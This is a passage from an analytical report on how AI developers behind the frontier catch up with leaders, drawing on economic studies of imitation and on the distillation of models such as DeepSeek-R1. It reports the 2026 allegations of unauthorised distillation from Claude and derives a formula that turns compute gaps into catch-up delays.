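Copying o1 also took little compute, because the new training needed little compared with pretraining. On the figures above, DeepSeek used less than $10^{24}$ FLOP to turn V3 into R1. If post-training now takes around half of the leaders' compute, as SemiAnalysis projected for late 2026, a follower may understand the next such idea just as quickly but lack the chips to carry it out.

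### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists measured the cost of imitation long before language models existed. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovators estimated the cost and time needed to imitate the other 14. On average, a legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long.

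Individual products varied widely around the averages, as Mansfield reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half of them, the ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because rivals couldn't easily get the know-how the innovator had gained from making related products.

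At a ratio of 0.65, a follower needs about two thirds of the leader's budget, far more than a tenth. The savings may be larger in AI, though. Mansfield and his colleagues counted factories and marketing as part of the cost of imitation, and an imitator has to build a factory however much it learns from the leader. In AI, most R&D compute goes to experiments, which are the part that knowledge can replace. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, attributes some of the variation in the ratio between products to the share of the innovator's costs that went into research.

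The 70% figure measures time from the start of the imitator's own research, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the lag between releases. If a leader takes a year to develop something and the follower starts on the day of release, the follower will be about eight months behind. If the follower starts earlier, because it heard a rumour or had the same idea, the lag is shorter. DeepSeek's R1 came just over four months after o1-preview.

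Patents did little to stop imitators. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. Secrecy sometimes worked better. For two unpatented products, Mansfield found that a patent would have made copying cheaper by forcing the innovator to disclose information it had kept secret. Leading AI developers also rely on secrecy, which makes staff who move to a rival more valuable.

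### Why a follower needs research of its own

Both followers already had relevant expertise. Baek's colleagues had come second at CASP14, and DeepSeek had its own reinforcement-learning method before o1. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A firm's R&D therefore both produces new knowledge and lets the firm use other people's.

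A simplified version of their model, leaving out knowledge from universities and other sources outside the industry, is

$$K_F = E_F + \gamma\,\varphi\,E_L$$

where $K_F$ is what the follower knows, $E_F$ and $E_L$ are the results of the follower's and the leader's own research, $\varphi$ is the share of the leader's results that leaks out, and $\gamma$ is the follower's absorptive capacity, between 0 and 1. Because $\gamma$ itself depends on the follower's research, a follower that cuts its experiments to save compute also learns less from the leader.

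Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms do research partly to learn, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 at 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. If firms do, they should spend more where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. The results mostly fit this prediction. R&D spending rose with the relevance of basic science, which takes more work to apply, but not with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more on R&D where rivals could copy more easily, although this result did not fully hold in every version of the analysis. The evidence is indirect because the study measured what firms spent, not what they learned.

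Hiring can only partly replace a firm's own investment in a field. Cohen and Levinthal point out that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate and need colleagues who can understand them. They also describe a "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which new developments matter and finds it increasingly expensive to return.

MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their R&D budgets on work other than final training runs. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the two companies may need some of those experiments to benefit from spillovers at all.

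### Does the follower gain more than the leader?

A spillover narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI doubts that most spillovers do, because they run both ways. Leaders read the academic literature and can study their followers' open models, for example to learn DeepSeek's methods for saving compute. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also move from universities, which have little compute, to the richest developers.

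The test comes out differently for each channel:

- A visible success helps only the follower, since the leader already knows that its own result is possible.
- A model's behaviour also mostly helps the follower, at least while the leader sells access to its best model.
- Published papers and open weights help everyone, and a follower that publishes more than the leader gives away more than it gets in return.
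- Gossip probably favours the leaders, because many of them are neighbours in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- Pay pulls staff towards the leaders. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high.

The leader also learns from the follower, but this hurts the follower little because the leader has more results to leak. Suppose the leader's research produces 100 results and the follower's produces 10, none of them the same, and each side understands everything it sees. If a fifth of the leader's results leak and the follower publishes all of its own, the leader ends up with 110 results and the follower with 30. The gap in knowledge falls from 10-fold to 3.7-fold. If the follower also leaked only a fifth of its results, the gap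 would be only slightly smaller, at 3.4-fold. The leader's secrecy matters far more. If only a twentieth of its results leak and the follower still publishes everything, the gap is 7.3-fold.

These numbers are invented, and counting results gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. A follower with 30 results still needs the compute for its final run. But the fact that spillovers run both ways is not by itself a good reason to think they leave the gap unchanged.

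Epoch AI has a better argument about how much firms gain from each other's research. It cites research that found a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. Market value is not the same as capability, as Epoch admits, but an effect of that size is far too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Epoch also objects that even a follower that knew the leader's whole method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. This delay is a serious problem for a follower that wants to take the lead, but one that only has to match today's frontier within a year would still have nine months to work out what the leader did.

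## Training on the outputs of a leader's model

A follower can also learn from the leader's model by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. In this kind of distillation, the leader's model is the *teacher* and the follower's is the *student*. Papers and rumours only help a follower work out what to try, while a teacher's answers give it finished examples of good work. The follower would otherwise have to pay people to write those examples or use compute to find them through reinforcement learning.

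### The original form: matching probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. They wanted to turn a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run, and they worked with models that sort inputs into categories. Such a model gives each category $i$ a score $v_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

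The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a photograph of a BMW gets a score of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are 70%, 21% and 9%. At $T=1$ both wrong answers are unlikely, but the truck is much more likely than the carrot, which reflects how the teacher generalises. The higher temperature makes this difference large enough to affect the student's training.

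The student has its own probabilities $q_i(T)$, and training adjusts its parameters to minimise

$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T) \;-\; \lambda \log q_y(1)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second shrinks as the student gives a higher probability to the correct category $y$, and usually works best with a low weight $\lambda$. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's influence on training by a factor of $T^2$, so multiplying that term by $T^2$ offsets the effect.

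On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The same small network made only 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

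### The common form: copying answers

A language model chooses among possible tokens each time it writes one, so the original distillation method would need the teacher's probability for every possible next token at each step. Outsiders seldom have these probabilities because companies with closed models usually hide them, along with the model's design and training data, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explain in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The teacher and student would also have to divide text into the same tokens for their probabilities to be directly comparable.

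What an outsider can get is text. The follower collects questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the student minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position the student sees the token that the teacher chose, but not how likely the alternatives were. With an unlimited number of answers to the same question, the average of this loss would equal the first term of the original one at $T=1$, because each token would turn up as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. With only a few answers per question, most of that information is missing. (Strictly speaking, only the first form is distillation, as Epoch AI notes, but people commonly use the word for both.)

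The follower can make up for some of this by choosing which outputs to train on. If it can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming, it can keep only the correct ones. But a leader may hold back part of the text. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a model trained on o1's answers gets the solutions without most of the working.

### Early copies of ChatGPT

Stanford's Alpaca (2023), a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model, was among the first well-known language models made this way. The developers of Vicuna, a similar model, claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

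Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training existing models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of its output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

Tests with right and wrong answers gave a very different result. Training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve the models' general knowledge, factual recall or programming, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers also tried a narrow collection of 6,000 questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of one test of factual knowledge, Natural Questions. Scores on that test were:

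| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one.

The crowd workers were so impressed because the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the best-trained imitation 81%. One imitation's explanation of a technique in reinforcement learning was laid out just like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. They also concluded that open developers would gain more from better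 base models (models that have only been pretrained). They acknowledged that they had used simple methods to collect data and hadn't tried using the teacher for reinforcement learning.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

Less than two years later, distillation produced large gains on tests with right and wrong answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1 to generate training examples for six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. These models learned from about 800,000 examples and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI says they had access to R1's probabilities, but the paper mentions only training on generated text, so this was the common form of distillation.

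The table shows the teacher, the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
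| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Shrinking a student model lowers its score more on some tests than on others. The smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. It reaches 47% on GPQA, but that overstates its ability, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would get 25% of them right.

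The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, so they differ from the larger ones in more than size. Size still probably accounts for most of the drop on GPQA. A student that DeepSeek built on Meta's general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.0%, almost the same as the Qwen student with 7 billion.

The 7-billion-parameter student is far better than GPT-4o at mathematics but no better at GPQA's science questions. Mathematics and programming made up 92% of its training tokens, which is consistent with this result.

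DeepSeek's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as in Gudibande and colleagues' largest experiment in 2023. They included long worked solutions, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers to the reasoning questions. The base models were also newer and stronger. Because all of these changed together, we can't tell which mattered most, but the results show that the earlier failure was not a general limit on distillation. The 2023 finding that student models improve mainly on what the examples cover has held up better.

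DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without training on another model's outputs. It gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B.

The distillation itself was very cheap. Generating the examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. The students went through them two or three times. For the largest of the four Qwen students, the $6ND$ rule gives

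$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.3 \times 10^{9}) \times 3 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000, at the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining V3. But most of the compute behind this student went into pretraining its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already paid for. A follower that has to pretrain its own base model must pay for that compute too.

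### How much compute distillation saves

We can estimate the compute saved by training on a teacher's outputs by asking how much more pretraining a model would have needed to reach the same score without the teacher. From the R1 students' results, Epoch AI estimates that the saving was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, neither is a good guide to the saving across a broad range of skills.

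For broad skills, Epoch relies on two other examples, and calls the evidence patchy:

- **Olmo 3.** This open model outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. At equal size, the $6ND$ rule turns that into six times less pretraining compute. Distillation was only one part of the training process, so Epoch treats the sixfold gain as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.
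- **OpenAI's "mini" models.** These distilled models are probably several times smaller than the originals but do only slightly worse on various benchmarks. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The votes probably make the mini models look better than they are. Crowd workers also thought the 2023 imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, and Epoch notes that the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. A smaller model also doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, because it may train on more tokens.

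Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. This agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimate of about a factor of four. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. On narrow skills, the reduction in compute can be much larger.

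The saving also depends on which part of training the follower replaces. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours of post-training, including 5,000 to generate examples. That comes to $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. A rival that copied R1's reasoning and skipped this step would have saved little on its final run, although it might have avoided many experiments. If post-training now takes more than half of the leaders' compute, as SemiAnalysis projected, using a teacher's answers to replace some of it would save much more.

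### What Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objected that the three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it called distillation itself a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post does not make that accusation.

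According to VentureBeat's report on the accusation, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, which leaves roughly 3 million for the other two. Anthropic said that MiniMax focused on programming and on getting models to use tools and work through tasks on their own, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has since made similar accusations against Alibaba and Z.ai.

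The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so 13 million exchanges would provide 130 billion tokens of training data, 30 times as much as the R1 students needed. Epoch AI, which rounds the number of exchanges down to 10 million, gets 100 billion. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 13 billion, three times the R1 dataset. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text was good enough to train on, or how much of it MiniMax used.

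Anthropic is in a position to count exchanges with its own model, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the count. Other signs of distillation are weak:

- Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have picked it up from AI-written text on the web.
- An analysis of characteristic words and phrases suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much to read into this kind of evidence, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on data from DeepSeek's.

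DeepSeek has addressed a related suspicion, that V3 learned from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's pretraining data came only from web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models. It also says that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3's base model may have learned from them indirectly. The statement covers only pretraining and predates the dispute over Claude.

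ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has taken a different approach from the accused companies by banning its AI division from distilling any other company's models, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before 2023, when it banned distilling closed models. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that some laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data.

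### What public documents show

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence that Chinese developers were training models on the outputs of US models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, reports that the practice has spread from universities into industry. Companies now develop software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

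Three of the papers show what this involves:

| Paper | Teacher | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, November 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Turned about 5,000 answers into 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Generated and scored material in languages other than Chinese to train smaller Qwen models |
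| Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, February 2026 | GPT-4o | Generated plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems to train a smaller model |

These cases show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, train on American models' outputs. They don't confirm Anthropic's allegations, because they involve OpenAI's models. The one case with a published count also involved only about a thousandth as many examples as MiniMax's alleged exchanges, and the 2026 paper used a teacher model already far behind the frontier.

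An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in July, and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

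If Epoch's several-fold estimate is about right, it is hard to establish that distillation is "the main reason". A fourfold saving from distillation is less than the tenfold yearly catch-up rate that is Ho's best guess, and that rate probably already includes some distillation.

### What distillation leaves out

A follower still needs a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on its own models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. It got large gains only after moving to models with at least 32 billion. Size is not the only factor, since DeepSeek later raised a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. Distillation improves small models much more, but the models distilled from R1 still perform worse when the base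 is small.

A follower also needs reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts, which gives the model practice in recovering from its mistakes. A model trained only on the leader's outputs gets little of this practice, and mistakes matter more in longer tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can never recover, it will finish only 37% of tasks that take 100 steps.

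DeepSeek left this stage out for the R1 students, and other teams later added it. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected their AIME results:

| Student of R1 | Distillation only | With added reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 69.8% (best of three projects) |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 79.7% |

The largest student matched R1's score of 79.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore added a lot that training on R1's answers had not. These results are for mathematics, where answers are easy to check. To train a model for a wide range of tasks, a follower has to build many practice environments with reliable scoring and pay for the compute to run them. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning no matter how much they distil.

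Gudibande and colleagues describe the teacher's capability as a rough upper limit for a model trained to imitate it, and add that the imitation inherits the teacher's weaknesses and biases. A follower can push a student past its teacher on some tasks by selecting answers carefully or doing further reinforcement learning, but that progress comes from the follower's own work. A follower also can't train on the outputs of a model that the leader keeps private.

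The student that recognised 3s without ever seeing one learned about them from the teacher's full probabilities. A follower that sees only the leader's chosen answers gets much less information about anything its questions don't cover, so the student's result is a poor guide to what the follower can expect.

### Why students do worse on private tests

This dependence on the questions asked can make a distilled model look stronger on public tests than it is. Gudibande and colleagues started their narrow dataset with ten questions from the validation set of the Natural Questions test (questions that developers use to check their progress), and ChatGPT wrote thousands more like them. Training on this dataset raised the score on that test by 5 to 7 points, while training on a much larger and more varied collection of ChatGPT's answers lowered it. A developer that chooses its questions with well-known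 benchmarks in mind will get the same kind of uneven improvement, even if it never trains on the test questions.

Tveit Ihle measured longer lags on private tests than on public ones. One possible reason is that developers don't know which questions to ask the teacher when a test is private. The difference doesn't prove that a developer has relied on distillation, because training towards public tests without a teacher has the same effect. A better check is to give the student and the suspected teacher the same new questions. If the student's score falls much further than the teacher's, the student has learned to handle familiar kinds of question without acquiring the broader skill.

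## Converting a compute gap into a delay

How long a follower takes to catch up depends on the catch-up rate, the growth of its own compute, and the compute it saves by learning from the leader. A short formula combines these into a number of months. The formula is original to this report, uses the quantities defined so far, and has not been tested.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a leader reaches a capability with a final training run of $C$ FLOP. The largest run the follower could have finished by that date is $C/G$, where $G$ is the compute gap between final runs. If the follower's compute grows $k$-fold a year, its largest run $t$ years later is

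$$\frac{C}{G}\,k^{t}$$

Meanwhile, the compute it needs is falling. The catch-up rate $g$ reduces the requirement $g$-fold a year, and help from the leader, mainly distillation, reduces it once by a factor $s$. After $t$ years the follower needs

$$\frac{C}{s\,g^{t}}$$

The follower catches up when these two amounts are equal. $C$ cancels out, which leaves $(kg)^t = G/s$, and so

$$t = \frac{\ln(G/s)}{\ln(kg)}$$

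Suppose a follower faces a tenfold compute gap, its compute grows fivefold a year, the catch-up rate is 3, and it gets no help from the leader. It would take 17 months to catch up if only its compute grew, and 25 months if only the compute required fell. With both happening at once, it takes 10 months.

Setting $t$ to one year gives the largest gap a follower can close in that time, $G_{\max} = s \cdot k \cdot g$. The table shows both results for different values of $k$ and $s$.

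| Growth of follower's compute ($k$) | Help from leader ($s$) | Months to close a tenfold gap, $g=3$ | Same, $g=6$ | Largest gap closed in a year, $g=3$ | Same, $g=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (none) | 10 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |
| 1 (no growth) | 1 | 25 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 18 |

A tenfold gap takes more than a year to close in four of the twelve cases, and in three of those the follower's compute doesn't grow. Help that cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, roughly in line with Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate for distillation, cuts every delay almost in half.

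### Why the follower's own growth matters so much

The catch-up rate is very uncertain, but the uncertainty matters less when the follower's compute is growing quickly. Ho's 80% interval for $g$ runs from 2 to 50. If the follower's compute is constant and it gets no separate help, closing a tenfold gap takes 7 to 40 months. If its compute grows fivefold a year, closing the gap takes 5 to 12 months, so the follower passes the one-year test at either end of the interval.

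Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. In its comparison of large models since late 2021, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. A Chinese developer growing at the average Chinese pace is therefore close to the rows with $k=3$. In those rows, a follower without help just misses the one-year limit if $g$ is 3 and meets it if $g$ is 6.

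A follower that only keeps its share of the world's AI chips would do slightly worse. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, based partly on chip sales, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Small followers can grow faster than these averages for a while, because they can rent what they need. Epoch AI estimates the time it takes to obtain compute at different scales:

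| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |

A follower can rent enough chips for a training run of roughly DeepSeek-V3's size, but would probably have to buy chips for a run ten times larger. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting on average, so a small follower's growth rate is a poor guide to how fast it can grow later.

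A developer can also increase the compute in its final training runs faster than its total compute by moving chips from other work. Epoch expected that leading developers could do this to keep their training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. A follower that does this can run fewer experiments and has fewer chips to serve customers.

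### When the leader's compute grows faster

The leader's later growth doesn't affect how long a follower takes to reach today's frontier, but it does affect the next one. If the leader's compute grows $k_L$-fold a year and the follower's $k_F$-fold, the gap itself grows by a factor of $k_L/k_F$ each year. Each year of the leader's progress then adds

$$\frac{\ln(k_L/k_F)}{\ln(k_F\,g)}$$

years to the lag. With growth of 5-fold for the leader, 3-fold for the follower and a catch-up rate of 3, that is 0.23 years, or about 3 months. A follower that was 6 months behind would be about 9 months behind the frontier of a year later, and 12 months behind the frontier of the year after that.

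The result is sensitive to the growth rates. When Epoch AI counted only the largest training run at each point in time, training compute grew 3.1-fold a year in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. At those rates, the delay grows by less than 2 months a year.

A developer's lag can grow even while the performance gap closes. Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer that spends a constant $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and the catch-up rate is 3, the small developer's lag grows by nearly 11 months every year, even though the difference in prediction error eventually shrinks towards zero.

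These predictions don't fit the history of Chinese models well. If compute had grown 4.8-fold a year for the leaders and 2.9-fold for Chinese developers since late 2021, the lag should have grown by about 11 months over four years. In its essay on compute-poor developers, Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag and guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute hasn't changed much either. But followers may also have got more help over time, as better models became available to learn from. To cancel out three years of 5-fold against 3-fold annual growth, $s$ would have to rise 4.6-fold, which is a lot but not impossible given Epoch's several-fold estimate for distillation.

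### What a match with measured lags can show

Most results in the first table are close to the measured lags. AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2 between 4 and 7 months behind, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. Another entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an average lag of 7 months for Chinese models since 2023.

It is tempting to conclude that the formula works, but very different assumptions lead to the same lag. All four rows below give about 6 months:

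| $G$ | $k$ | $g$ | $s$ | Lag in months | Lag without the help ($s=1$) | Lag if the follower's compute stops growing ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| 35 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

The last two columns are the relevant ones for a government choosing a policy. Stopping distillation would add 19 months in the third row and nothing in the first. The first row is the least realistic here, because a catch-up rate of 16 probably already includes some distillation. We can't tell from a measured lag of 6 months which row is closest to the truth.

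A mismatch between the predicted and observed lag is more informative than a match. With a tenfold gap, a catch-up rate of 3 a year, no growth and no help, the lag should be 25 months. If followers with a tenfold gap are actually 4 to 8 months behind, at least one of the other three assumptions must be wrong for them.

We can also use the formula to estimate the compute gap from the lag. If $k \cdot g$ is 15, a lag of 4 to 8 months means that $G/s$, the gap left after the follower has used the leader's help, is between 2.5 and 6. A follower that started with a tenfold gap would then need help that reduces it by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The evidence on distillation is consistent with this estimate but can't confirm it, because nobody has measured $G$ well for the same followers and dates.

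### Ways to get the wrong answer

Counting distillation twice makes the delay look too short. Scher's median rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, $g=16$, already includes distilled models. At that rate, with $k=5$, a tenfold compute gap takes about 6 months to close. Adding a separate distillation factor of $s=3$ would wrongly cut that to about 3 months. A separate $s$ is appropriate only when $g$ excludes distilled models, as the rate of 6 from Ho and colleagues' main method does.

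Mixing two kinds of compute gap overstates the delay. By Denain and Wu's figures, the gap between OpenAI and MiniMax is 15-fold for final runs, 35-fold for R&D compute and about 160-fold if one mixes the two. With $k=5$, $g=3$ and no help, these gaps convert into delays of 12, 16 and 22 months.

The gap between final runs is the right one to use because the published catch-up rates also describe final runs. But it can make a follower's position look better than it is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have a harder time affecting individual training runs than an entire ecosystem. A follower may manage one large run and still lack compute for experiments and customers. Converting the R&D gap into a delay requires knowing how fast the R&D compute needed to reach a known capability falls, and there is no good estimate of that.

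The formula also leaves out the minimum time for working out a method and training a model. If a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, and the follower needs two months to work out what the leader did, it can't catch up in less than five months, however much compute it has. The 4-month result in the first table would then be too short. This minimum doesn't matter for gaps that take a year to close, because the follower has time to do both while it waits for compute. It also doesn't apply to a follower that was already working on the same idea, as DeepSeek may have been before o1-preview.

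A follower with small training runs may also have a lower catch-up rate than the published average, since some methods help more at larger scale. If $g$ is 2 instead of 3 for such a follower, a tenfold gap at $k=3$ means a delay of 15 months instead of 13.

The formula leaves out inference compute. A follower could match the leader's training and still be unable to let its model work as long on each task. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that this may matter less than it seems. They point to the time horizon, a measure by the AI testing organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon has no theoretical upper limit, but so far adding inference compute has extended it with sharply diminishing returns. Even so, a follower with fewer chips can carry out fewer tasks at once.

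### Published conversions

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2024) estimated how far a shortage of good chips would set back Chinese developers. He assumed that export controls worked perfectly, so these developers got no chips better than those of 2020. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years as chips improve, so by 2027 the same training run would cost a Chinese developer about ten times what it would cost a developer with the newest chips. He also assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, and concluded that restricted developers would be two to three years behind.

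This is consistent with the formula, which gives a delay of 28 months for $G=10$, $k=1$, $s=1$ and $g \approx 2.7$ (a halving every 8.4 months). Scharre's 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 5.3 to 13 months, gives a delay of 18 to 43 months. Each further year without better chips would add 4 months.

Measured lags are far shorter than Scharre's model projects, but that doesn't refute it. Chinese developers did get better chips, by buying export-compliant ones such as the H800 and by renting others abroad. Scharre also described his cost projection as an upper bound, and his model leaves out distillation.

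The Institute for Progress converts a 16-fold gap in training compute into a delay of 13 months, which is closer to the measurements. In the formula, that delay requires $k \cdot g$ to be about 13, close to the 15 in the first row of the worked cases. With $s=4$ for distillation, the delay falls to between 6 and 7 months.

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would lag the US by only 3 to 6 months through 2028, despite the US having five times as much compute. Its scenario assumes that China concentrates its chips in a single project with 10% of the world's AI compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. With $g=3$ and no help, the formula gives a lag of 2 to 3 months if the Chinese project's compute grows fivefold a year, and 4 to 8 months if it doesn't grow.

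### What happens if the leader stops

All of these conversions assume that the catch-up rate would continue regardless of what the leader does. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) instead models a follower that gets part of its progress from the leader, and asks how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped.

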